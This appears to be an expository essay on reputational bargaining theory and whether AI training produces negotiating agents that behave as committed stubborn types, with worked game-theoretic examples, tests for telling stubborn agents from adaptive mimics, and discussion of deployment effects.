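# Whether training selects AI agents that behave like committed stubborn types

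## What a stubborn type is, and what it would mean for training to select one

In bargaining theory, a stubborn type is a player who demands a fixed share of the gains and never accepts less. Suppose two firms pool an order with one supplier and earn a rebate of 100, and each firm has a software purchasing agent negotiate its share. The supplier pays the rebate only if the agents agree on a split before a deadline. One agent demands 60 and rejects anything less, even if 59 is the only offer with a minute left. Once the other agent is convinced of this, it accepts 40 because the alternative is 0.

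Inflexibility helps here because the opponent adjusts to it. Economists' theory of reputation builds on this observation and shows that even a small chance that a player is stubborn improves the terms it gets. The theory takes stubborn types as given, and *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), lists the origin of commitment among the field's open questions. That question is easier to study for AI agents, because researchers can observe and repeat their training to see whether it produces stubborn types.

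The standard definition comes from Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). A stubborn type always demands a fixed share α, between 0 and 1, accepts any offer of at least α, and rejects every smaller one. In the rebate example, α is 0.6. Abreu and Gul called such players irrational, while other economists call them obstinate, insistent or behavioral. Recent work such as *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) still models them as players who insist on their share and never concede.

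A stubborn type is one kind of commitment type, a player that follows one fixed rule no matter what it would gain by breaking the rule. The stubborn type makes a constant demand, but other commitment types follow more elaborate rules. Fanning and Wolitzky describe some whose demands rise over time to penalize the opponent for delay, and others that copy a tough bargainer for a long time and then concede to any demand.

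### The bargain as a game

The Nash demand game reduces the bargain to one simultaneous move. Each agent names a share. If the two shares fit within the total, each agent gets what it named, and otherwise neither gets anything. With only three possible demands, the payoffs are as follows, the row agent's first:

| | Demands 40 | Demands 50 | Demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
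| **Demands 50** | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three Nash equilibria are 60 against 40, 50 against 50, and 40 against 60. In each of these cells, neither agent could do better by changing only its own demand. The rules don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. If the row agent can only play 60, the outcome is 60 against 40, because the column agent's best reply in the bottom row is 40. If both agents can only play 60, they end up in the bottom right cell and get nothing every time they meet.

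Chicken keeps only the choice between yielding and holding out. Let two agents that both yield split the rebate evenly:

| | Yields | Holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Yields** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Holds out** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Each agent prefers that the other yield, and both do worst when neither does. There are two equilibria in which one agent holds out and the other yields, and a third in which each holds out with probability 0.2. In the third, both choices earn 48 on average: 0.8 × 60 for holding out, and 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 50 for yielding. The average payoffs are the same if one agent in five always holds out and the other four always yield. In both populations 4 bargains in 100 fail, so an observer can't use the failure rate to tell whether any stubborn types are present and has to test the agents individually.

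### Four look-alikes

Plenty of agents would ask for 60 and turn down 50 without being stubborn types.

A patient bargainer asks for more because it loses less by waiting. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns making offers. When the offers come quickly, a player's share is r_j / (r_i + r_j), where r_i is the rate at which delay reduces its own gains and r_j is the opponent's rate. An agent that loses 2 percent a day, facing one that loses 3 percent, gets 3 / (2 + 3), or 60 percent. If the rates were swapped, it would get 40 percent.

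Another agent may refuse a rebate of 50 because it has a better outside option, such as a second supplier that offers its firm 60 outright. Its refusals should stop when the second supplier withdraws.

An agent may also have a high true valuation, meaning that a deal has to bring in a lot to be worth making. If the pooled order costs the firm 60 in extra storage, for example, any share below 60 is a loss. This case is the hardest to tell from real stubbornness. Fanning and Wolitzky report a model by Deepal Basak in which each player has a private minimum acceptable share, high or low. Its equilibrium matches the one with stubborn types: players with the high minimum insist on it, and the rest imitate them before conceding. Fanning and Wolitzky also report a more general result by Weinstein and Yildiz, that for any commitment type's behavior in a repeated game, one can construct a payoff-maximizing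 player, with different payoffs and information, for whom that behavior is the only reasonable course.

To identify a stubborn type, one has to know an agent's payoffs as well as its behavior. This is rarely possible with human bargainers. The experimenter sets an AI agent's payoffs in the task, though training may have instilled others. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing negotiation, separates possible explanations for stubborn behavior by listing each party's worst acceptable price, outside option, urgency and strategic stance as separate entries.

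The remaining look-alike is the mimic, an adaptive agent that acts like a stubborn type for as long as it benefits from doing so. Abreu and Gul's rational players begin by choosing a stubborn type to imitate. People do this too. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) ran laboratory bargaining experiments in which a subject might face a computer with a fixed demand. Fanning and Wolitzky report that subjects made the computer's demand more often than a control group that always faced other people, although many still asked for an equal split.

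### Three tests

Three questions separate the stubborn type from these look-alikes.

- **The known-commitment test:** does the demand move when the agent knows that its opponent is committed?
- **The cost test:** does the demand move when refusal becomes costlier?
- **The no-audience test:** does the demand persist when no one can observe or remember it?

The table applies them to the rebate. Every agent in it wants 60 and faces an opponent that will never offer more than 40. The mimic expects a reputation for toughness to earn it an extra 50 in later bargains.

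| Agent | Knows the opponent is committed | Same, and refusal costs 30 | Same as the first column, but with no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn type | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Patient bargainer | Accepts 40 | Accepts 40 | Accepts 40 |
| Outside offer of 60 | Refuses | Accepts 40 | Refuses |
| Storage costs of 60 | Refuses | Accepts 40 | Refuses |
| Mimic | Refuses | Accepts 40 | Accepts 40 |

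The patient bargainer gives in at once, since waiting is useless against an opponent that never moves. The agent with the outside offer leaves because leaving is worth 60 and staying is worth 40, but a penalty of 30 for leaving reduces the 60 to 30, which makes staying better. The agent with the storage costs would lose 20 by accepting and nothing by refusing, but with the penalty it would lose 30 by refusing. Refusing gains the mimic 50 in future bargains. The penalty reduces that gain to 20, and refusing is worth nothing once the audience is gone.

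The cost test works only if the penalty for refusing exceeds anything the agent could plausibly gain by refusing. A mimic whose reputation was worth 500 would still refuse if the penalty were 30. In the no-audience test, a policy that learned to refuse under observation, where refusing benefits it, may keep refusing where it doesn't. By the definition, such an agent is now a stubborn type rather than a mimic, however it became one.

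Cruder measures, such as the share of feasible deals an agent closes, can mislead. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models against six families of simulated counterpart and found that each model kept its own bargaining style throughout. All but one closed more than 90 percent of the feasible deals, so keeping a steady style evidently didn't prevent agreement. But the counterparts made concessions too, and a simple program that gave up only 1 percent of its remaining room to concede with each offer still closed 92 percent. A high deal rate against a counterpart that concedes is therefore weak evidence that an agent is flexible, and a low deal rate doesn't show that it is stubborn. The exception among the 13 models, the older GPT-4o-mini, closed 52 percent of feasible deals and captured only 36 percent of the surplus in those, which looks more like poor bargaining than a firm demand.

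Opening offers are also a poor guide to whether an agent is a stubborn type. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), language-model buyers that could exchange only numbers opened rigidly at the bottom of a range from $225,000 to $235,000, yet some of the median prices reached $230,000. Bargaining can also waste surplus when no agent is a stubborn type. The language models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) agreed on procurement contracts 98 to 99 percent of the time, but they took about three rounds, and only about two-thirds of the possible surplus was left after the cost of delay.

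### How training changes a policy

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen to what it does. In a language model, this rule is stored in the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. A reward is a score for the outcome, such as the size of the share the agent won. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes training by reward as a way to specify what an agent should want without prescribing how it should behave. Ding also distinguishes policies that respond only to the current state from policies that respond to the whole history. A stubborn type needs no information beyond the current offer.

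Gradient-based training changes the weights in small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. In its simplest form, each step is

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, G for the total reward that followed, and π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ ln π(a | s), gives the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the update raises the action's probability when G is positive and lowers it when G is negative.

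Suppose a policy with a single weight holds out half the time and is trained with a step size of 0.01. If it holds out and wins 60, one update raises the probability of holding out from 50 to about 57 percent. If it holds out and receives a penalty of 30, the probability falls to about 46 percent. The update doesn't account for why the agent held out, so a refusal gets the same reward whether it came from a fixed habit or a shrewd calculation. Language-model training is often even less discriminating, because it can assign a single reward to a whole response, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a single score covers a negotiation that ends at 60, the update can reinforce an early refusal to accept 50 whether or not the refusal helped.

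Population training keeps many policies, lets them play one another, and copies or further trains the successful ones. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) used a population of eight agents in a video game, where an agent that won less than 45 percent of its games became a candidate for replacement by a stronger one. Three of the eight followed hand-written rules, and the designers included them so that the learning agents would not forget old skills. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 75 percent of an agent's opponents from its own past versions and the rest from a pool of 20 fixed policies. The presence of fixed policies in a population is therefore not evidence that training selects them, since the designers may have put them there.

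Developers usually freeze a model's weights when training ends, so users meet a fixed policy. A fixed policy can still respond to the opponent's behavior, so a deployed model is not necessarily a commitment type. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the policy of a frozen language model as a function of both the task and the record of past attempts and rewards, so the model's behavior changes as the record grows. A stubborn type is a much narrower kind of policy, one whose demand stays the same whatever the record contains.

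Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show such adaptation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents faced simple fixed strategies drawn at random and had to work out which one they faced from play alone. In later tests against particular strategies, the agents moved to the best reply within a single 100-round episode. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

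An agent that can adapt does not necessarily use that ability well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave language-model negotiators information about the other side's preferences. The models represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably do better, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. Whether a given frozen model is stubborn therefore has to be tested.

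### Three claims in one phrase

"Training selects stubborn types" can mean three different things.

The fixed-rule claim is that the trained policy is itself a stubborn type. If so, the policy should refuse on all three tests, even where refusing clearly loses reward. This could happen if training never included situations where refusing is a mistake, because no update would then have corrected the refusal.

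The mimicry claim is that training produces an adaptive agent that holds out as long as it benefits from doing so. It predicts that the agent will act like a stubborn type in ordinary bargains but give in when tests remove the benefit. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a simple model to explore a related question: when training favors behavior that merely earns reward, and when it favors reasoning about how to get reward. It conjectures that more varied training favors the reasoning. If the parallel holds, training on a narrow range of bargains would tend to leave a habit of refusal, while training on a varied range would tend to produce the mimic. But this extrapolates from a toy model that was not about bargaining.

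The chosen-agent claim places selection outside the training run. A developer may instruct an adaptive model never to go below 60, or customers may keep buying whichever purchasing agent wins them the larger share. Another essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggests working out which actions a pattern of thought would choose and then how far those actions help it gain influence in deployment. By this method, a customer's choice between two products can count as selection, just as a gradient step does. A test of the chosen-agent claim should therefore cover the whole deployed system, including its instructions, because the model might yield readily without them.

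The claims also depend on one another, because if every agent in a market were adaptive, and every agent knew it, no one would have reason to read a refusal of 50 as commitment. Mimicry therefore works only where some agents really are stubborn, through training or through someone's choice, or where opponents believe that some are. The difference between a mimic and a stubborn type matters most when two hard bargainers meet. Two mimics hold out in what economists call a war of attrition until one of them gives way, whereas two stubborn types that each demand 60 never agree.

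## How a small chance of commitment pays a patient player

The economic theory of reputation grew out of Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store. Suppose a chain has a shop in each of twenty towns, and a local rival in each town decides, one town after another, whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 2 in that town. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market and earn 0, or start a price war and lose 1. The rival earns 0 by staying out, earns 0.5 in a shared market and loses 0.5 in a price war.

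Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the chain can't deter later rivals by fighting the early ones. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the rival enters and the chain shares the market. Since nothing can change that outcome, the chain has no reason to fight in the town before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All twenty rivals therefore enter, and the chain earns nothing.

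### A little doubt about the incumbent

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changed one assumption by having rivals think there is a small probability that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. An ordinary chain can then fight to pass for a tough one. The chain's reputation is the probability that rivals assign to its being tough.

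In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, with the payoffs above, a rival stays out if the chain's reputation exceeds 0.5 to the power of the number of towns left. With a reputation of 0.1, rivals stay out as long as at least four towns remain, because 0.5⁴ is 0.0625 and 0.5³ is 0.125. An ordinary chain therefore earns 2 in each of the first 17 towns, 34 in total, without fighting. Even a reputation of one in a thousand keeps rivals out when more than ten towns remain.

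The rival in the third town from the end does enter. An ordinary chain then fights with probability 1/3, so the rival expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. If the chain fights, Bayes' rule raises its reputation to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the rival wasn't certain of a fight.

The chain also has to care about later towns. An ordinary chain gives way at the first entry if it values profit in the next town at less than a third of profit in the current one.

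In *Predation and Reputation*, a companion paper with more institutional detail, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) also found that fighting early entrants can be rational because it deters later ones. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the further point that the chain may fight even if every rival knows its payoffs are ordinary, so long as each rival is unsure whether the others know.

### Counting the doubts

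In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved a much more general result that holds in every Nash equilibrium. It compares a player's earnings with its Stackelberg payoff, what it would get by committing first to its best action if the other side responded optimally.

For a worked example, suppose a purchasing agent meets a new supplier every week. The agent submits a sealed bid, either low or at list price, while the supplier submits a sealed asking price. If the bid covers the asking price, they trade at the asking price. The agent's bids then become public. The payoffs are as follows, the agent's first:

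| | Supplier asks low price | Supplier asks list price |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent bids low** | 60, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent bids list** | 60, 10 | 20, 50 |

Without reputation, the agent may get stuck bidding list price against suppliers that ask list price, earning 20 a week. Its Stackelberg payoff is 60, because a supplier that is sure of a low bid asks the low price. A supplier that expects a low bid with probability q earns 10 by asking low and 50 × (1 − q) on average by asking list, so it asks low once q is above 0.8.

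Now let suppliers begin with a probability of 0.01 that the agent is a commitment type that always bids low. In fact the agent is adaptive, but it decides to bid low every week. Call its reputation μ. The probability q is at least as large as μ, because a low bid could come from the commitment type or from an adaptive agent. The commitment type is certain to bid low, so after a low bid Bayes' rule gives

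new μ = μ / q

Since q is never more than 1, a low bid never reduces the agent's reputation. A supplier asks list price only if q is 0.8 or less, and in that case the low bid multiplies the reputation by at least 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. But the reputation is a probability and can't exceed 1. If K suppliers have doubted the agent and then seen it bid low,

0.01 × 1.25^K ≤ 1, so K ≤ ln 100 / ln 1.25 = 20.6

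At most 20 suppliers can ever ask this agent for list price, however long it trades. They may be scattered over time, and there may be far fewer than 20. If suppliers expect even adaptive agents to bid low, there may be none.

The cost depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a gain of 1 next week. In the worst case all the doubting suppliers come first and the agent earns nothing from them, so its average discounted payoff is 60 × δ^K. This gives the following guarantees:

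| Initial reputation | Most doubts possible | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 7.3 | 49.1 | 58.8 |
| 0.0001 | 41 | 0.8 | 39.7 | 57.6 |
| 0.000001 | 61 | 0.1 | 32.5 | 56.4 |

An agent with an initial reputation of 0.01 gives up at most 10.9 of the 60 to build its reputation if its discount factor is 0.99, and at most 1.2 if it is 0.999. At 0.9, the agent is guaranteed only 7.3, which is less than the 20 it could get by always bidding list price, so an impatient agent has no reason based on the theorem to hold out. The initial reputation matters much less than patience, because dividing it by ten thousand only triples the number of possible doubts.

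*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) presents a later proof, by Olivier Gossner, that adds up the errors in the opponents' predictions. The total expected error can't exceed ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, and each doubting supplier adds at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, which gives the same limit of 20.6 doubts. This proof also works when opponents see actions imperfectly. In one of the paper's examples, a firm chooses high or low effort, and customers buy its customized product only if they think high effort is more likely than not. With an initial reputation of 0.01, at most 6 customers can doubt a firm whose effort is visible. If they see only a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, the limit on the expected number of doubts rises to about 81.

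### What the bound requires

The opponents must consider it possible that the player is the right commitment type, here one that always bids low. The other types they consider possible make no difference, however strange.

Opponents must also be able to see the action the player wants to be known for, which is why the bids in the example are sealed and simultaneous. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which a customer first decides whether to buy and the firm then chooses its effort. Customers who don't buy never see the firm's effort, and there is an equilibrium in which the firm earns nothing even though customers think it might be committed to high effort. The chain store doesn't have this problem because its response to entry goes unseen only when rivals stay out, which is the outcome it wants.

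Older proofs assumed that opponents could see all of the history, or a long stretch of it. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that in one class of games a sufficiently patient player gets its commitment payoff however short its opponents' memories are. The player must still expect a long future. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the 1989 result requires the player to expect, with high probability, to play for arbitrarily many periods. If an agent's owner will retire it after 15 bargains, its opponents might doubt its commitment in all 15.

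Finally, each opponent must care only about the current encounter. A supplier that will be back next week may be sure the agent will bid low today and still ask list price, because it worries about how the agent will react later. Mailath and Samuelson give an example, adapted from Schmidt, in which player 2 is certain that player 1 will take its committed action but also assigns a probability of 0.1 to a type that punishes any departure from an alternating pattern. Following the pattern earns player 2 almost 9.5 a round. Making the best reply would earn 10 with probability 0.9 and at most 1 with probability 0.1, which averages 9.1 at best, so player 2 sticks to the pattern. Player 1 can then earn little more than 1 a round, though its Stackelberg payoff is 10.

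Results for long-lived opponents must get weaker as the two sides become more equal in patience, because no theorem can guarantee 60 out of 100 to both sides. The strongest results apply where the committed action already holds the opponent to the worst payoff it could be forced to accept, as fighting does in a version of the chain-store game, because the opponent then has no worse punishment to fear. When both sides may be stubborn, as in Abreu and Gul's bargaining model, reputation can lead to a war of attrition instead of a quick concession.

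### Why reputations fade

Even against short-lived opponents, a mimic can't keep its reputation forever if they see its actions imperfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003, published 2004) that opponents eventually learn that such a player is not a commitment type, unless it would choose the committed action in a single encounter.

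If suppliers saw every bid, one list-price bid would expose the agent, but they see only noisy reports, so a single lapse proves nothing. Once suppliers are nearly sure of the agent, one more report hardly changes their minds. A lapse then barely hurts its reputation, so it has an incentive to lapse occasionally. Over time, the reports accumulate and reveal the pattern. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied the case in which the player can't see what its opponents believe about it, and Mailath and Samuelson note that reputations are temporary there too.

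This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which concerns a patient player's average payoff as calculated at the start. Most of that payoff can arrive before the reputation fades. Cripps and colleagues hold patience fixed and ask what opponents believe in the distant future. A real commitment type's reputation never falls on average, so a long enough record, even a noisy one, can distinguish it from a mimic.

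### The reward goes to the mimic

In the Fudenberg–Levine theorem, the player guaranteed a high payoff is adaptive. It could copy the commitment type in every period, so in equilibrium it does at least as well as the commitment type would, and it does better whenever departing from the commitment type's rule raises its payoff. The bound is therefore not a reason to expect training to select stubborn types, even though holding out earns a high payoff.

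In the twenty-town game, an ordinary chain with a reputation of 0.1 earns 34. A chain that fought every entrant would average 33.25 under the same payoffs, because it would keep fighting in the last towns, when it had little or nothing left to gain. The real fighter earns only 0.75 less over the whole game, but we need evolutionary models to tell whether real fighters can survive in a population despite this small disadvantage.

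The bound also depends on the probability that opponents assign to commitment types, not on how common those types really are. If suppliers put that probability at 0.01 and the true figure is zero, the limit is still 20 doubts. Experience might teach suppliers that such agents are rare, but if their estimate fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the limit would rise only from 20 to 30.

The word "selection" in Fudenberg and Levine's title refers to selection among equilibria. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) explains that a repeated game without commitment types can have a wide range of equilibrium payoffs for the patient player, and that adding a commitment type rules out the low ones. These models take the commitment type as given, and Mailath and Samuelson write that the field would benefit from a better model of which commitment types are likely. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) studies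 reputation without any commitment types, in a model where every type of the player is tempted to break its promises.

So the theorem supports the mimicry claim more than the fixed-rule claim.

### A deployed model as the long-run player

A deployed AI model seems at first to fit the theorem well, because one frozen policy meets thousands of counterparts, each of which may deal with it only once. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models users and an AI agent in this way. The user considers only the current task but updates a belief about the agent's type after each one, and the model works equally well for a crowd of anonymous users who share public information. *Trust or Check?* (2026) also has users who return to the same AI system and judge it by its past performance. Both papers are about whether an AI system is reliable, but the same kind of updating could apply to its demands.

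How well this result applies depends heavily on whether suppliers share records. If a thousand suppliers pool their records of the purchasing agent, at most 20 bargains go badly for the agent. If each supplier remembers only its own dealings, the limit is 20 per supplier, or 20,000 in all, and a supplier that meets the agent only once can't use what it learns. A marketplace that published its agents' past bids would do far more to help an agent build a reputation for stubbornness than any change to the agents themselves.

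Even with shared records, suppliers need to know whose record they are looking at. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies AI agents that can abandon one identity and start again under another. It finds that reputation does less to keep an agent honest when a new identity is easy to get and a good record is quick to rebuild. The same should hold for toughness. An agent that gave in once could return under a new name as a possible stubborn type, so suppliers would have less reason to treat a clean record as a sign of commitment.

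Developers also replace models. Mailath and Samuelson report a bound by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for a long-run player that may be replaced at the end of any period without its opponents' noticing. If λ is the probability that the player stays for another period, the purchasing agent's guarantee is

60 × (1 − [(1 − δ) × ln(1/μ) + ln(1/λ)] / ln 1.25)

With a discount factor of 0.999 and an initial reputation of 0.01, an agent that is never replaced is guaranteed about 59. The guarantee falls to 56 if the agent is replaced once every 100 bargains on average, and to 30 if it is replaced once every 10. Replacement can also help, because opponents who are never sure which version they face can't permanently learn its type. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something like this keeps renewing opponents' doubt. But when a developer announces a new version, suppliers may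 return to their initial belief, and the agent may again have to accept losses to build its reputation.

Counterparts may have evidence besides past bargains. A supplier with access to the same model and instructions could run the known-commitment test on a copy and find out that the agent gives in. Mailath and Samuelson describe an analysis by Hu in which customers receive a separate signal of the firm's type in every period. In the effort example, the guarantee becomes useless if that signal is wrong less than about 22 percent of the time. A noisier signal only weakens the guarantee. Mimicking commitment should therefore be harder for a model that anyone can download and test than for one whose instructions are secret.

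The theorem also assumes that counterparts draw the right conclusions from a record and act on them, which language models may not do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) placed language models in markets where an expert seller knows more than the consumer about what the consumer needs. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts, because the language-model consumers didn't enforce honesty. Consumers that don't punish a record of dishonesty might not yield to a record of stubbornness either, in which case holding out would only lose deals.

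A deployed model differs most from the theorem's long-run player in how it is trained. The basic gradient update credits an action only with the reward that follows it within the episode. If each episode is a single bargain, a low bid to a doubting supplier earns 0 where a list-price bid would have earned 20, and the update ignores the concessions that the low bid wins from later suppliers. The discount factor from one bargain to the next is effectively zero. A longer episode could change this. If suppliers share records within the episode and respond as the theorem assumes, always bidding low in N bargains guarantees at least 60 × (N − 20), compared with 20 × N from list-price deals. The guarantee is higher only when N is more than 30. With shorter episodes, the firm that owns the agent or the developer that sells it still gains from a reputation, and either could compensate for the training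 by choosing an agent that holds out or instructing one to do so.

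## Delay and lost surplus when both bargainers may be stubborn

The guarantee for a patient mimic depends on its opponents caring only about the current encounter. When two purchasing agents bargain with each other, both care how the whole bargain ends, and each may suspect the other of being stubborn. Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook covers a simpler case, in which only one side might be stubborn.

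Agents A and B again bargain over the rebate of 100, but with no deadline. They take turns making offers, and each day of delay reduces the value of each firm's share by 2 percent. B thinks A may be a stubborn type that demands 60, while A knows that B is adaptive. Myerson proved that if offers come quickly enough, A gets almost 60 with almost no delay, even if the chance that A is stubborn is tiny. A would get nearly 60 even if it were less patient than B, whereas in Rubinstein's model relative patience decides the split.

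Fanning and Wolitzky sketch the proof. If A keeps insisting, B must give in by some final date, because refusals that B didn't expect keep raising A's reputation. Suppose that date is L days away, where L is small. B could take 40 now. If A drops the act early, B gains at most about 1.2 × L, because A could get 60 by holding out until the final date and won't settle for much less. If A keeps up the act for nine-tenths of the time left, B ends up at least 0.6 × L worse off than if it had accepted at once, because it has waited that long for its 40. So B waits only if it thinks there is at least a 1/3 probability that A will drop the act during those nine-tenths.

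When A doesn't drop it, A's reputation rises by a factor of at least 1.5. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining tenth of the time, then to the last tenth of that, and so on. A reputation of 0.05 can grow by this factor at most seven times without exceeding 1. If offers come quickly, more than seven of these steps fit into even a short wait, so the final date must be almost immediate.

In a repeated game, fear of later punishment can stop a long-lived opponent from making its best reply. Abreu and Gul point out that this cannot happen in bargaining, because accepting an offer ends the game.

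### The war of attrition

Abreu and Gul let each side be stubborn with some probability. Each agent starts by naming a demand, and an adaptive agent picks a stubborn type's demand to copy. If the two demands add up to more than the total surplus, each agent waits for the other to concede.

Myerson's result explains why two adaptive agents that both demand 60 don't settle on 50 each. If A lowers its demand to 50, it reveals that it is adaptive, while B may still be stubborn, so B can then get about 60. A therefore loses as much by conceding a little as by conceding completely, and it only has to decide when to accept 40. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds whatever the order and timing of offers, as long as both sides can make them frequently.

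Call the agents i and j. Let α be an agent's demand as a fraction of the total, r the rate at which delay reduces its gains, and c the rate at which its opponent expects it to concede. Agent i can take 1 − α_j now, or it can wait and hope to get α_i. It is indifferent between the two when

r_i × (1 − α_j) = c_j × (α_i + α_j − 1)

The left side is what i loses per day by not taking the share on offer. The right side is the chance per day that j concedes, multiplied by what i gains if that happens. Rearranging gives the rate at which j concedes:

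c_j = r_i(1 − α_j) / (α_i + α_j − 1)

With both demands at 0.6 and both discount rates at 0.02, each agent concedes at a rate of 0.02 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent a day. If j conceded faster than this, i would strictly prefer to wait, and if j conceded more slowly, i would give up at once.

Without stubborn types, this reasoning leaves several equilibria, including ones in which one particular player always gives up immediately. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 12*, slides for an MIT course, that, oddly, the player who values the prize less wins more often in the equilibrium where both hold out for a while. This happens because the opponent has to concede faster to make waiting worthwhile for that player. Adding stubborn types removes this oddity and leaves a single equilibrium.

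They do so because only adaptive agents concede. Each day that i holds out, its reputation grows at the rate c_i. If it starts at μ_i, it reaches 1 after

T_i = ln(1/μ_i) / c_i

Both reputations have to reach 1 on the same day. If A's reached 1 on day 75 while B might still be adaptive, an adaptive B would concede that day, since it would be certain that A never will. But an adaptive A would expect this and wouldn't concede on day 74, which contradicts the assumption that it concedes at a steady rate until its reputation reaches 1.

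If T_A and T_B differ, the agent with the longer time is the weaker one, and it must sometimes concede at the start. When it doesn't, its reputation jumps just enough for the two agents to finish building their reputations at the same time. Only one agent can have a positive probability of conceding at the start, because if both did, each would do better to wait a moment and see whether the other conceded.

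### Equal and unequal reputations

In the first case, both agents demand 60, and each has a 0.05 probability of being stubborn. Both reputations would reach 1 after ln(20) / 0.04, or about 75 days. Because they would do so at the same time, neither agent concedes at the start. An adaptive agent is indifferent between conceding now and waiting, so its expected payoff is the 40 it would get by conceding now. The two payoffs add up to 80, so a fifth of the surplus is lost.

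Now lower B's initial reputation to 0.01. B would need 115 days, so it is the weaker agent. Its probability of conceding at once is

1 − μ_B / μ_A^(c_B/c_A) = 1 − 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.8

The exponent is 1 here because both agents concede at the same rate. If B doesn't concede at once, its reputation rises to 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, the same as A's. An adaptive A therefore expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, while an adaptive B still gets 40.

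| | Reputations 0.05 and 0.05 | Reputations 0.05 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B concedes at once | 0 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive A's payoff | 40 | 56 |
| Adaptive B's payoff | 40 | 40 |
| Surplus lost | 20 | 4 |
| Bargains that never end | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,000 |

In the tied case, nearly all the loss comes from delay. Half of the bargains end within nine days and more than nine in ten within a month, but at 2 percent a day even these waits lose a significant share of the surplus. Bargaining continues forever only if both agents are stubborn, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. A test that recorded only the deal rate would show more than 99 percent agreement and miss almost all of the loss.

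The tied case is also bad for both adaptive agents. If neither could be stubborn, equally patient agents would split the rebate 50–50 at once. Because either side might be stubborn, each adaptive agent earns 10 less, or 40, and a real stubborn type earns slightly less than that, about 39.6. When the reputations differ, A gains more than it did in the tied case and much less of the surplus is lost, because B usually concedes instead of holding out.

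A deployed agent may bargain with several parties at once. In *Reputational Spillovers*, one party is in two disputes and is either stubborn in both or adaptive in both. If it concedes in one, the other opponent learns that it is adaptive, and both disputes end immediately. A purchasing agent bargaining with a hundred suppliers that share information also couldn't concede to one without weakening its position against the rest.

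### Does the loss disappear when stubborn types are rare?

The surplus lost to delay depends on which demands the agents can credibly make. Suppose that stubborn types on both sides only ever demand 60. If both agents' initial reputations for stubbornness fall from 0.05 to one in a million, the concession rates don't change, because they depend only on the demands and the discount rates. The war of attrition can last 345 days instead of 75, but each adaptive agent still gets 40. The loss stays at about 20, the amount by which the two demands exceed the total surplus.

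Now suppose B can also copy a stubborn type that demands 55. A gives up more by waiting when B offers it 45 rather than 40, so B has to concede faster to keep A willing to wait. B's concession rate becomes 0.02 × 0.45 / 0.15, or 6 percent a day, compared with 5.3 percent for A. B's reputation therefore grows faster than A's, and A becomes the weaker agent. The table assumes that both agents have the same initial reputation, whichever demand B makes.

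| Initial reputation of each | B's payoff if it demands 60 | Chance that A concedes at once if B demands 55 | B's payoff if it demands 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 28% | 44.2 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 54% | 48.0 |
| One in a million | 40 | 78% | 51.8 |
| One in a trillion | 40 | 95% | 54.3 |

The lower the initial reputations, the longer the agents would have to hold out before one became certain that the other was stubborn, and the more it matters that B's reputation grows faster. But A can undercut B in the same way. If many demands are available, this competition pushes both agents toward compatible demands. As the initial reputations approach zero, the division approaches the one in Rubinstein's model, which is 50–50 if the agents are equally patient. Abreu and Gul show that if the two reputations shrink at similar rates and each side has a possible stubborn type within one point of every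 share, the loss eventually falls to at most 4 points.

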